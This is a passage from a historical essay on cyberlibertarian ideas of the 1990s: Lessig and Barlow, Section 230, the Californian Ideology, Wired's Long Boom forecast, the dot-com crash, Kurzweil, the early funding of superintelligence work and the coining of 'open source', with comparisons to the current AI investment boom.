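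Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, explained why the Internet had looked ungovernable and why it would not stay that way. One of his early articles on the subject, *The Zones of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1996), appeared directly after Johnson and Post's in the same journal, and he developed the argument in his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). Lessig argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices, and architecture, meaning how the world around them is built. A town can slow drivers with a speed limit, which is law, or a speed bump, which is architecture. Online, the architecture is software, so whoever writes the code decides what users can do.

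The early Internet's protocols did not require users to reveal who or where they were. This made regulation difficult, but it was a design choice by engineers, not the "act of nature" Barlow described, and other engineers could change it. Lessig expected companies to do so, because sellers want to know who their customers are. Governments could then regulate people indirectly by telling a few companies how to write their code.

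Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had already drawn on Lessig's work in her separate opinion in *Reno*. She compared age-checking software to a nightclub bouncer and called the prospect of dividing the Internet into zones for adults and children "promising". She agreed that most of the law was unconstitutional, but only because the technology was not yet widespread. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. Lessig's account has held up better than Barlow's or Johnson and Post's. Johnson and Post knew that software could be used to create borders within cyberspace, but did not expect them to follow territorial borders.

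### Whether the network would govern itself

On 1 July 1997, five days after the *Reno* decision, the Clinton White House published a framework for electronic commerce that was similar in outlook to Wired. It called for the private sector to lead, warned that rules for fast-changing technology would probably be out of date before governments finished making them, and praised the Internet's "tradition of bottom-up governance". The White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997) records that Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow the framework's principles. Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, described the framework as a commitment by government not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

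The administration held back where business wanted it to, but it had not given up its authority. It promised to enforce contracts, prevent fraud and protect intellectual property, and warned that it might step in to protect children's privacy. It still wanted encryption systems with spare keys that police could obtain. Barlow had written that legal concepts of property did not apply in cyberspace and had mocked the "increasingly obsolete" industries that claimed to own speech. The framework sided with those industries. In 1998 Congress gave them a copyright law that made it illegal to break the digital locks on films and music. It also responded to voters' worries about their children with a law that limited the information websites could collect from children under 13.

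Section 230, a short provision of the Telecommunications Act, mattered more than the framework in the long run. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because it moderated its discussion boards, so a company that removed nothing would have been safer. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to reverse this result. Under it, a service does not count as the publisher of what other people post there, and services that remove objectionable material in good faith are protected. Its supporters had intended it to replace Exon's amendment, but Congress enacted both. Section 230 survived *Reno* because nobody challenged it in that case.

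The law that Barlow denounced as an attack on online freedom also gave online communities the legal freedom to set their own rules. The social contract he hoped for therefore depended on an act of Congress. Without that law, anyone who ran and moderated a discussion board might have faced ruinous lawsuits.

Some online communities have governed themselves much as Barlow hoped. Volunteers write and police Wikipedia under rules they made themselves, and engineers still agree on the Internet's technical standards in open working groups. But most people online now spend their time on services owned by a few companies, under terms they did not write. They can leave these services more easily than most people can leave a country, but they can't vote out the management. Barlow rejected government authority over cyberspace because it lacked the consent of the governed, and that objection also counts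 against these companies.

Most assessments of the Declaration on its thirtieth anniversary made this point. Even ECAEF, a foundation that promotes Hayek's school of economics, concluded that the physical and political realities of the Internet had "largely disproven its core thesis". It called cyberspace a "corporate protectorate" and said that Barlow had not foreseen the need for regulation. Jovan Kurbalija, who directs a foundation that trains diplomats, went further in CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance*. He argued that cyberspace does not exist, because every message is a physical event in a country with laws, and that Barlow's myth provided "ideological cover" for Section 230.

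Kurbalija is right about the physics, but the dates do not support his history. The House approved an early version of Section 230 in August 1995, six months before Barlow wrote the Declaration, and its sponsors wanted to help companies remove pornography. At most, the myth helps explain why later politicians were slow to amend Section 230. Evelyn (2026), writing for the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, took a gentler view in *You weary giants of flesh and steel*, arguing that the fight for independence on the Internet continues.

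### The Californian Ideology

The most influential political attack on this way of thinking appeared some months before the Declaration. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught at the University of Westminster in London, published "The Californian Ideology" in 1995 in the magazine Mute and on the mailing list Nettime. They argued that Wired and its circle had combined the hippies' love of freedom with the right's love of markets, and that faith in technology held the two together. Barlow fits the description well, since he wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead and had worked on Dick Cheney's first campaign for Congress.

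In *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, Uluorta and Quill (2022) identify two promises in the essay that are in tension. One is an "electronic agora", where people speak freely to one another without government in between. The other is an "electronic marketplace", which would depend on the talents of a "virtual class" of skilled workers. Barbrook and Cameron thought the ideology appealed to this class because it let well-paid employees imagine themselves as rebels. It had much less to offer people who could not afford a computer. Barbrook and Cameron also noted that Jefferson, the hero of Wired's editors, had owned slaves.

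Barbrook and Cameron's best argument was that the American government had paid for the Internet's early development, as it had for much of the computer industry, and that California's farms and cities depended on water from public dams and canals. In France, the state had put free terminals in millions of homes for Minitel, an online service that people used to book train tickets years before the web existed. Public agencies had built a good part of cyberspace, which refutes Barlow's statement that nobody could build it like "a public construction project". This does not show that the state should have kept control. The Internet grew fastest after private companies took over its main American links in 1995, while Minitel remained a largely French network. Barbrook and Cameron wanted a mixed economy of state, business and volunteers.

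Louis Rossetto, the editor of Wired, sent a furious reply dismissing Barbrook and Cameron's remedies as nineteenth-century nostrums. He found the worry about information haves and have-nots laughable, and compared it to complaining in 1948 that not everyone owned a television. He was largely right that falling prices would spread the technology, but the Telecommunications Act also subsidized connections for schools and libraries by up to $2.25 billion a year. Other Silicon Valley boosters called the two men "looney lefties", according to *The Internet Revolution* (Barbrook and Cameron, 2015).

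In 1997 the political theorist Langdon Winner made a related criticism in an essay on what he called cyberlibertarian myths. He described a set of beliefs that combined the inevitability of technical change with radical individualism and free-market economics, and promised that democracy and community would follow. He mainly objected that these writers treated individual computer users and giant telecommunications companies as if they wanted the same freedom. Removing rules from both may leave the individual with less power than before. He also doubted that online groups could replace real communities, because people can leave an online group as soon as it asks something of them, but have to deal with neighbours they dislike.

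Later events support Winner's warning about companies more clearly than the rest of his critique. But neither essay describes in much detail what a good regulator would have done, and the Communications Decency Act was a vivid, recent example of bad regulation.

Barbrook still thinks the essay was right. He cheerfully admitted to Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron had written it partly to attract students to a new master's course. They had been too busy to do any research in California, so they relied on books, magazines and the Internet. The course went well until the dot-com boom, when companies hired their students away at enormous salaries. He regretted only that they had not said more about the collapse of the Soviet Union, which made the free market look like the only choice left. According to Diggit Magazine's *Richard Barbrook on The Californian Ideology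 and the future*, if he wrote a similar essay now, he would call it "The Shenzhen Ideology" and write about China.

He also told Schneider that ideology does not create reality and that economic conditions matter far more. If he was right, a business-friendly administration left the booming Internet industry alone for its own reasons, not because Wired's readers believed that governments were helpless. This explanation is probably true of Washington, where Magaziner consulted companies and trade associations. It is less convincing for the small groups discussing superintelligence, which had no lobbyists and little money at stake and were driven mainly by the ideas themselves.

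### Software, chips and AI

These groups mainly concluded from the disputes of 1996 that nobody can police software. They had watched the government try and fail to control encryption, and some later cited that failure as proof that regulating AI was hopeless. The inference was reasonable if one expected, as some of them did, that a lone programmer would write the first superhuman machine on a desktop computer. Officials would then always be too late to stop AI, as they had been with PGP.

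But the data centres that train the most capable AI systems hold many thousands of specialised chips and can draw as much electricity as a city. A handful of firms design the chips, one company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company builds the machines that print their finest patterns. With so few suppliers, a government can influence who gets the chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. Smugglers have got some through, and the US government has since loosened some of the rules, but the controls have made large-scale training in China harder and more expensive.

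The comparison with encryption fits much better once training is over. A trained model is a file of numbers, and if its makers publish it, nobody can take it back. Running the largest models still requires expensive hardware, though any given level of ability needs less hardware each year. Rules on AI are therefore most likely to work before a model is released, while it is still in a building that inspectors can visit.

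Kurbalija lists AI queries among the physical events that happen under some country's law. He also says that Section 230 protects AI companies from liability for what their systems write. This is doubtful, because the provision covers material that someone else supplied, and a chatbot generates its own answers. Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not apply to chatbots.

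## The Long Boom forecast of 1997 and the dot-com crash

The July 1997 issue of Wired was already on sale when the Clinton White House published its framework for electronic commerce on 1 July. The magazine's cover showed a smiling globe chewing a flower, with a forecast of 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world, followed by "You got a problem with that?" Peter Schwartz, a professional futurist, and Peter Leyden, Wired's managing editor, wrote the cover story, "The Long Boom". Schwartz chaired the Global Business Network, a consultancy that Stewart Brand had helped to found. Karpf notes that the consultancy was an investor in Wired.

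### A history written from 2020

Schwartz and Leyden wrote as if they were looking back from 2020. Karpf describes the usual method of such pieces as assuming that everything has turned out well, working backwards to find what made it possible, and calling the result a scenario rather than a prediction, because a prediction can be wrong.

New technology and the opening of countries to trade and investment drive the story. The technology arrives in five waves: personal computers, telecommunications, biotechnology, nanotechnology and alternative energy. Computers and networks make office work more productive, as machinery had done for factory work. Biotechnology transforms medicine and farming. In 2015 engineers learn to build things atom by atom, much as Eric Drexler had proposed, and hydrogen fuel cells replace petrol engines. A four-page fold-out showed all this as a timeline. In *What hath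 Wired wrought?*, a critic who signed as valis (1998) described computers and telecommunications as a "golden river" running up through the economy and politics until it reached a global civilisation in about 2018.

In the forecast, governments mainly have to avoid interfering. Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom* quotes the formula that every country adopts: deregulate, privatise, welcome foreign investment and cut the deficit. Schwartz and Leyden expected growth to come first and pay for a richer American government to spend more on social problems.

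Near its end, "The Long Boom" also raised the question of what would happen when the generation born in the 1980s and 1990s met "a new species of their own making: Homo superior". Vernor Vinge had told NASA four years earlier that such a meeting would end the human era. The Wired article presented it as one of several interesting surprises, along with a signal from extraterrestrials.

Some readers were immediately furious. Betteridge (1997), in *The New Victoriana*, pointed out that a hydrogen car may emit only water, but the hydrogen, the car and all the steel for China's and India's roads still have to be made. He was angrier about a passage in which the Chinese authorities hold their country together by "occasionally using draconian measures". The article's timing was also unlucky, because Thailand let its currency collapse on 2 July, and the financial crisis that followed hit several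 of the Asian economies that free-market writers most admired.

### Compounding the growth rate

The boom "could eventually double the world's economy every dozen years", according to a passage quoted by the trading blog Slope of Hope. Doubling in twelve years requires growth of about 5.9 per cent a year. In 1999 Schwartz and Leyden expanded the article into a book with the entrepreneur Joel Hyatt. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20-Year Boom* reports that the book gave a range of 4 to 6 per cent.

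Small differences in a growth rate become large over 25 years. An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* becomes (1 + *g*)^25 times as large. That is 2.7 times at 4 per cent, 4.2 times at 5.9 per cent and 4.3 times at 6 per cent.

From 1997 to 2022 the world economy grew by about 3 per cent a year at market exchange rates, which made it 2.1 times as large. Adjusting for lower prices in poor countries gives China and India more weight and raises growth to about 3.6 per cent a year and the multiple to 2.4. Both figures fall short of the bottom of the forecast range. If the economy had doubled every dozen years from the start, it would have been roughly twice its actual size in 2022. Schwartz and Leyden's word "eventually" allowed for a slow start, but a boom that needed most of its 25 years to get going would hardly match the one described on the cover.

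Leyden defended the forecast in a later essay, which Karpf quotes, by pointing out that the number of Internet users had grown from 25 million to 4 billion and that China had lifted 800 million people out of extreme poverty. The fall in poverty matters more than anything else in the 1997 article. But Schwartz and Leyden had also expected growth to democratise China, and it did not.

### Ten dangers and eight technologies

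The best-remembered part of the article is a half-page sidebar listing ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short. It went viral in November 2021, when Twitter users marvelled at how accurate it seemed, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021) confirmed that it was real. Kottke, in *Revisiting the Long Boom*, prints the whole list and marks seven of the ten as having happened. Leyden himself says that all ten appeared in some form. The original wording requires more than that, and the table below judges each danger by that wording.

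| Danger | What had happened by mid-2022 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A new Cold War between the US and China | Tariffs from 2018, restrictions on Chinese technology firms, tension over Taiwan | Largely happened |
| New technologies fail to raise productivity | US productivity growth was strong until about 2004, then weak | Partly |
| Russia becomes a kleptocracy or threatens Europe | Both; Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022 | Happened |
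| European integration breaks down | Britain left, but the EU had gained 13 members and most of them use the euro or are due to | Did not happen |
| Climate change disrupts the food supply and causes famines | The climate warmed; food prices jumped several times, mostly for other reasons | Partly |
| Crime and terrorism make the world pull back in fear | The attacks of 11 September 2001 and long wars, but less crime in America and more trade | Partly |
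| Pollution causes a wave of cancer that overwhelms hospitals | The US death rate from cancer fell by about a third after 1991 | Did not happen |
| Energy prices soar and alternatives fail to appear | Oil reached $147 a barrel in 2008, but solar and wind power became cheap | Partly |
| A plague kills upward of 200 million people | Covid-19 killed about 15 million in 2020 and 2021 | Partly, at under a tenth of the toll |
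| A cultural backlash stops progress dead | A strong backlash from 2016, but progress did not stop | Partly |

Two of the dangers came true, two did not, and six came true in a weaker form. The list is still impressive for 1997, but Karpf complains that "The Long Boom" did so little with it. The article did not estimate how likely the dangers were or suggest how to prevent them, although several, such as epidemics and climate change, are problems that only governments can do much about.

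The list of ten dangers also omits the one that worried Vinge, a new technology that works extremely well and does harm. New technology appears in the list only as something that might fail to deliver.

*The end of the Long Boom* (Dunn, 2022) checked many of the technology forecasts on the article's 25th anniversary. *DopeZine vol. 1*, by members of the Straight Dope Message Board, an amateur forum, checked others.

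| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intel makes a chip with a billion transistors around 2010 | Intel reached the mark in 2005, by Dunn's account | Early |
| Videophones catch on around 2005 | Skype added video calls in 2006; smartphones later made them routine | About right |
| Americans vote from home in the 2008 presidential election | Some states accept electronic ballots, mostly from soldiers and citizens abroad | Wrong |
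| Electric cars end the age of oil in 2008 | They made up about one in seven new cars in 2022 | Wrong |
| Hydrogen fuel cells replace petrol | Fewer than 100,000 fuel-cell vehicles were on the road in 2022 | Wrong |
| Fossil fuels remain a main source of power, but clean | They supplied about 80 per cent of the world's energy and were not clean | Half right |
| Engineers build objects atom by atom in 2015 | Only in laboratory demonstrations | Wrong |
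| People land on Mars by 2020 | Only robots have landed | Wrong |

The correct predictions are about chips and communications, and most of the wrong ones are about energy, materials and travel. Schwartz and Leyden took the rate of improvement in one industry and applied it to others that have to build factories, satisfy safety inspectors or replace a billion cars.

### What the New Economy meant

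Economic statistics supported the optimists in 1997 and soon became even more favourable. The New Economy was the belief that computing and globalisation had permanently raised growth and weakened the cycle of booms and recessions. It had supporters well beyond Wired. The Business History Conference's *What was the 'New Economy'?* quotes Lawrence Summers, the Treasury secretary, telling Congress, "We are growing faster than ever before." President Clinton held a White House conference on the subject in April 2000.

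The *Economic Report of the President* (2001), which Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers published as he left office, gives the official case. Output per hour in private business outside farming grew by 1.4 per cent a year before 1995 and by 3.0 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000. Unemployment fell to 3.9 per cent without setting off inflation. Information technology made up only 8.3 per cent of the economy but produced almost a third of its growth from 1995 to 1999.

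The council then estimated the sources of the extra 1.6 percentage points of productivity growth. It attributed hardly any to the temporary lift that a boom usually gives, and almost none to a better-educated workforce, because education had been improving at the same rate before. It attributed about 0.4 points to more equipment per worker and the rest to greater efficiency, both in making computers and in the businesses that used them. A similar calculation in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) credited about two-thirds of the acceleration to the use and production of information technology.

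Clinton's economists were more careful than Wired. They called it a grave error to think that "the basic rules of economics no longer apply". They could not tell from five years of data whether productivity growth had permanently sped up or whether productivity was rising to a higher level, after which growth would fall back to its old pace.

The second explanation was closer to the truth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth* series shows strong gains until 2004, with a peak of 4.3 per cent in 2002, the year the stock market hit bottom. Growth fell to 1.1 per cent by 2006 and averaged only 0.8 per cent from 2011 to 2018. The believers in the New Economy were therefore right that computers had made American workers more productive, but the faster growth did not last as they had expected.

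### Dow 36,000 and the crash

The boldest forecasts were about share prices. In September 1999, with the Dow Jones index just above 10,000, the columnist James Glassman and the economist Kevin Hassett published *Dow 36,000*. Their best guess was that the index would reach 36,000 within three to five years, which would have required it to rise by 28 to 52 per cent a year. In another 1999 book, the fund manager Charles Kadlec predicted that it would reach 100,000 by 2020.

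Glassman and Hassett started from a real puzzle, which was that shares had earned much more than government bonds over long periods even though, by their measure, shares were no riskier for a patient investor. They expected people to notice this and accept a lower return from shares, which would push prices up. In a standard formula, a share's price is *D*/(*r* − *g*), where *D* is its dividend, *g* is the rate at which the dividend grows and *r* is the return investors require. Suppose the dividend is $1 and grows by 5 per cent a year. Investors who require 8.5 per cent will pay about $29 for the share, but if they come to accept 6 per cent they will pay $100, more than three times as much for a share in an unchanged company.

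The forecast was fragile because the formula's price goes to infinity as *r* approaches *g*, so a tiny error in either number can justify almost any price. Investors kept demanding extra return for holding shares. Glassman later told Regan (2021), in *Remember ‘Dow 36,000’?*, that he and Hassett had measured risk only by the ups and downs of prices. He recalled the advice of an older economist, Allan Meltzer, "Never associate a date with a number," and regretted having suggested that the rise would come soon.

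The Nasdaq index, which included most technology companies, peaked at 5,048 on 10 March 2000, six months after the book came out. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78 per cent to its low of 1,114, wiping out about $5 trillion. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value. Pets.com, an online pet shop, raised $82.5 million from investors in February 2000 and announced in November that it was closing. The Nasdaq did not pass its old peak until 2015.

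Glassman and Hassett had also bet a critic that the Dow would be above 23,000 after ten years. They lost and each gave $1,000 to the Salvation Army, according to *The Ghost of Dow 36,000* (Lair, 2026). The index first closed above 36,000 on 2 November 2021, 22 years after the book's publication, having risen by a little under 6 per cent a year. This does not vindicate the book's argument that shares were far too cheap in 1999, because any index that keeps growing will eventually reach 36,000.

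### Whether Wired was selling hype

Karpf counts the Long Boom among Wired's biggest misses, along with "Push!", a March 1997 cover story that forecast the end of the web browser. He suspects that the magazine's forecasts became wilder for commercial reasons. The company had failed to go public in 1996, and its value depended on investors believing that its editors had a sense of the future that others lacked.

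Todd Lappin, whom Karpf identifies as the former Wired editor who disputed this, admitted that both stories had made him cringe at the time. But he thought they had "proved generally correct", sometimes to his own surprise, because technology did change everything. In 2010 a veteran of the magazine had reached a humbler conclusion after finding an old file of quotations from its first five years. *Predicting the Present, First Five Years of Wired* (Edge, 2010) concludes that "all predictions of the future are really just predictions of the present".

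Lappin and Karpf are partly arguing about different claims. Wired was right that networks would transform business and daily life, and it said so earlier than most newspapers. The Long Boom, which set out to spread what it called a "radically optimistic meme", also said the changes would bring peace, clean energy and prosperity for nearly everyone. Karpf has the better case on those claims.

Lappin and Karpf also disagree about whether worrying is any use. Lappin thinks it changes little, except perhaps to slow things down somewhat. Karpf replies that worriers ask questions such as what a president should put in an executive order on AI. Wired had little patience with such questions in the 1990s. Karpf's *That old WIRED ideology* compares three of the magazine's interviews from 1994. John Malone, who ran a cable television company, said the government could help him by shooting Reed Hundt,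 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and the interviewer suggested that Malone might want to say he was joking. When Wired interviewed Hundt, the first question was "Why are you so unpopular?" Hundt had ordered cable companies to cut their prices by 7 per cent, and Karpf points out that the magazine never considered whether this was good for customers. Readers who learned about regulation from Wired would not have thought that a regulator might help with a more serious problem.

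### Kurzweil's exponential economy

Ray Kurzweil made the strongest attempt to turn the boom's optimism into a theory. He published his essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" in March 2001, after the Nasdaq had lost more than half its value. He argued that people expect change to continue at its current pace, when in fact the pace keeps increasing. He estimated that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

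Kurzweil's main evidence was the price of computation. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, began only in the 1960s, but he traced a similar improvement back to 1900 through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each technology improved more slowly as it matured, and another replaced it. He therefore expected a new technology to replace chips when they reached their limits.

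The mathematics in the essay is simple. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

1. The power of computers is proportional to *W*.
2. People use computers to design better ones, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that power. This gives d*W*/d*t* = *aW*, whose solution is exponential growth.
3. Spending on computers also grows exponentially, at some rate *b*. The equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *a*e^(*bt*)*W*, and now the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

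Kurzweil's argument depends on the assumption that twice the knowledge produces new knowledge twice as fast. If discoveries get harder, as Robin Hanson had argued on the Extropians' list in 1998, knowledge might instead grow at a rate proportional to the square root of *W*. The solution to the equation in the second step then rises with the square of time, which is respectable progress but not explosive growth. Kurzweil's long record of computer prices is good evidence for his assumption in computing, at least over the 20th century, but it provides little evidence about medicine or energy.

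Kurzweil nevertheless applied his law to the whole economy. He thought official statistics understated productivity because they missed improvements in quality, and that investors undervalued shares because they expected steady rather than accelerating growth. A section of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is headed "Get Eighty Trillion Dollars—Limited Time Only".

In the same book, he compared the dot-com crash to the railway bust of the 19th century, which followed a frenzy of investment but left tracks that stayed in use. He argued that the dot-com boom and bust were swings in what investors expected, while use of the Internet grew smoothly throughout. Sales figures support this. American online retail sales rose from about $28 billion in 2000 to about $45 billion in 2002, when hundreds of Internet companies were closing.

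Kurzweil's theory did badly on the harder test of productivity. If accelerating returns applied to the economy, output per hour should have grown faster after 2005, when computers were thousands of times more powerful than in the 1980s. It grew more slowly, averaging 1.4 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, compared with 2.1 per cent since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*. Unmeasured improvements in quality may explain some of the gap, but they would have had to increase a great deal just as the slowdown began.

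### Dot-com money and thinking machines

Money from the boom also funded some of the first organised work on superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the money. Brian Atkins had started HyperMart, a free web-hosting service for small businesses, and sold it to a larger Internet company in 1999. The institute survived the crash because it was a nonprofit, with no shares to lose their value, and needed little more than a salary for Yudkowsky, who worked from home.

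The institute's later money also came from the Internet. Peter Thiel, who had co-founded the payments company PayPal, began giving substantial sums in 2006. PayPal had raised $100 million in March 2000, the month the market peaked, and eBay bought it for $1.5 billion in 2002. If PayPal had tried to raise the money a few weeks later, it might well have failed, and the institute would have lost its most important early donor. The field's first funders had made a lot of money from lightly regulated networks. This does not prove that they influenced the institute's opinions about policy, but the institute had few donors who would have pushed it to favor more regulation.

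In 1997 Ben Goertzel and several partners founded a company called Intelligenesis, later renamed Webmind, in New York. He wanted to build a mind as a network of small, specialised programs spread over many computers and eventually over the Internet. Some would reason, some would learn from text, and intelligence would emerge from their interaction. To pay for this, the company sold software that sorted documents and tried to predict share prices from news and online discussion. Webmind raised about $20 million and employed more than a hundred people, many of them in Brazil.

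Webmind ran out of money and closed in spring 2001, when investors were no longer willing to fund speculative long-term projects. The market downturn explains when the company closed better than it explains why it had not built a thinking machine. Goertzel restarted the work within months at a much smaller company, Novamente, and after a quarter of a century his successive designs have not produced a general intelligence either. But Webmind had a large influence through one of its employees, a young programmer from New Zealand named Shane Legg. He later wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and in 2010 co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

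The crash seems to have changed few people's views of the singularity. When the Extropians answered their poll in early 2002, after the Nasdaq had fallen most of the way to its low, they still expected the next great upheaval in 2017 on average. Kurzweil kept his dates. Yudkowsky did change his mind in these years about how dangerous superhuman AI would be, but his reasons concerned the goals such a machine would have, not the stock market.

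They were mostly right not to be swayed, because Vinge and Kurzweil had based their forecasts on computing power, which kept increasing. The fastest computer in the world at the end of 2000 performed about 5 trillion calculations a second. In June 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator reached 36 trillion. The American and Japanese governments had paid for these machines, so this part of the trend did not depend on investors' moods. The slowdown in productivity a few years later deserved more of their attention than the crash did, because it suggested that better computers do not automatically speed up everything else.

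### The AI boom and 1999

Since at least 2023, economists have compared the boom in AI investment with the dot-com years, and by 2026 they had plenty of figures both for and against the comparison.

At the start of 2026, investors were again paying very high prices for American shares. One common measure, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years, stood at about 40, compared with a peak of 44 around the end of 1999. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $650 billion in 2026, most of it in data centres. OpenAI, whose revenue in 2025 was around $13 billion, had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20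 trillion.

The leading AI companies, however, make large profits. In 2000 investors valued Cisco, which sold the equipment that ran the Internet, at about 200 times its annual profit. Early in 2026 they valued Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, at about 40 times. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, calculated in October 2025 that AI investment had risen by less than 0.4 per cent of American output since 2022, compared with 1.2 per cent in the dot-com boom. He thought a crash was possible but less likely to bring down the banks, because the companies were paying for much of the building out of their own profits. They have borrowed more since then, which weakens that argument.

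Productivity growth has revived too. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the American trend at 2.5 per cent a year, up from less than 2 per cent between 2009 and 2019, and says that it would rival the surge of 1997 to 2005 if it continued. But *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve database FRED, shows that productivity fell by 1.5 per cent in 2022 before rising by 2.1, 2.9 and 2.3 per cent in the next three years, an average of only about 1.5 per cent over the four years. So some of the revival may be a recovery from the disruption of the pandemic.

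Bold forecasts for share prices are back as well. The Dow passed 50,000 on 6 February 2026, while Kevin Hassett was directing economic policy at the White House, and two days later President Trump predicted that it would double by 2029. Lair calculates that the index would have to rise by about 19 per cent a year. Even a lasting improvement in productivity would not guarantee such gains. American productivity grew faster in 2002 than in any year of the dot-com boom, but by then people who had bought the Nasdaq at its peak had lost more than three-quarters of their money.

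## How the term "open source" was coined in 1998, and openness as a norm for AI

Netscape's stock-market debut in 1995 had made it a symbol of the dot-com boom, but by the end of 1997 the company was losing the browser market to Microsoft. On 22 January 1998 it announced that it would publish its browser's source code, the instructions programmers write, which software companies usually keep secret. Programmers had been sharing code for decades without attracting investors' interest. Within two weeks of Netscape's announcement, a few of them had agreed on a new name for the practice, "open source". The name came from Christine Peterson, the executive director of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group she had founded with Eric Drexler.

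### A name for shared code

Foresight was also interested in AI, and its staff believed that neither AI nor nanotechnology could be safe without secure software. Peterson (2018), in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, recalls weekly meetings on computer security in late 1997, where people saw promise in code that anyone could inspect. The usual name for such code, "free software", confused newcomers, who thought "free" referred to the price. Early in February 1998, Peterson came up with "open source software". Drexler liked the term, as did the programmer Todd Anderson and Mark S. Miller, who had once proposed software markets with Drexler, but a friend in marketing thought "open" was overused.

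Peterson was not a programmer and doubted that programmers would accept a new term from her. She and Anderson went to a strategy meeting at VA Research, which sold computers running Linux, the operating system that volunteers led by Linus Torvalds had written over the Internet. Anderson used the term while discussing something else. A few minutes later another person used it, apparently without noticing. Eric Raymond, a programmer and writer who was advising Netscape, had endorsed it by the end of the meeting, and he then promoted it to the press.

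The accounts differ on when and where this meeting took place. In *The Revenge of the Hackers*, Raymond (1999) puts it on 3 February in Mountain View. The Open Source Initiative (2006), which he and Bruce Perens founded later that month to define and protect the term, gives the same date but says Palo Alto. Peterson says 5 February, three days after a meeting at Foresight's office where people were still talking about free software. Her date leaves more time for the conversations she describes, but Raymond wrote much sooner after the event. Foresight Institute's anniversary page, *1998*, follows Peterson's dates but then places the coinage in 1997, which must be a slip.

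The words "open source" had appeared together before Peterson used them. *Who Invented Term Open Source* cites a September 1996 press release in which Caldera announced an "open source code model" for an operating system. But hardly anyone used the phrase then. Whitacre (2025), in *OSI Really Did Initiate Open Source*, searched about 53 million posts to computing newsgroups and found it in 0.004 per cent of those written before the Open Source Initiative and 0.686 per cent of those written after.

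Peterson says the problem with the name "free software" was that it confused people, not that it was political. Raymond thought managers associated the name, fairly or not, with communism and hostility to property, and he wanted to "re-brand the product" for large companies.

### The hacker ethic and Brand's remark

The politics that Raymond wanted to play down went back to a group of MIT students around 1960, who stayed up all night to use one of the first computers that a person could work with directly. They called themselves hackers, which then meant enthusiasts and not burglars. Steven Levy, in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984), listed six beliefs that they had shared without writing them down:

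1. Nobody should limit access to computers, or to anything else that teaches people how the world works.
2. All information should be free.
3. People should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation.
4. Hackers should judge one another by their hacking, not by degrees, age, race or position.
5. People can create art and beauty on a computer.
6. Computers can change people's lives for the better.

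The practical case for the second belief was that nobody had to write a program twice, because everyone could start from the best version and improve it. Levy's illustration of the first belief shows its limits. In a perfect hacker world, he wrote, anyone annoyed by a traffic light would be welcome to open the control box and try to make it work better. But a mistake at a crossroads could kill somebody rather than just crash a program, as it did at MIT.

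Richard Stallman, who had worked at MIT's AI laboratory, turned the ethic into a project. In 1983 he announced that he would write a complete operating system that was free, meaning that users could run it for any purpose, study and change it, and pass on copies, changed or not. His licence requires anyone who distributes the software to give recipients the same rights. Stallman considers a program whose source code is secret unjust even if it works perfectly. Raymond defended sharing mainly because it produced better software. That argument is easier to sell to companies, but it gives no reason to share when sharing makes things worse.

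Stewart Brand supplied the slogan "information wants to be free" in November 1984 at the first Hackers Conference, which he helped to run and which Kevin Kelly had thought of after reading Levy's book. According to Fortune's *Information wants to be free and expensive* (2009), Brand was answering Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had complained about companies that refused to sell a product and also refused to let its engineers have it. The transcript in Brand (1985), *How the Information Economy Is Being Created and Shaped*, shows that he began with the half people forget, that "information wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable". He then added that it also wants to be free, because distributing it costs less and less, and described the two as "fighting against each other".

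Brand was describing two economic pressures, not saying what anyone ought to do. Both are very strong in AI, where a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model that anybody with the file can copy for almost nothing. The hackers in the room also disagreed about sharing. Mark Miller told them he was a hacker and had always thought intellectual property was a good idea.

### Why many reviewers might find bugs fast

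Raymond made his argument in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay he first presented in full in May 1997. In the cathedral model of software development, a few experts work in private and release a program when they think it is ready. In the bazaar model, the leader constantly releases unfinished versions and anyone may send in corrections. Torvalds, for example, sometimes released more than one version of Linux in a day.

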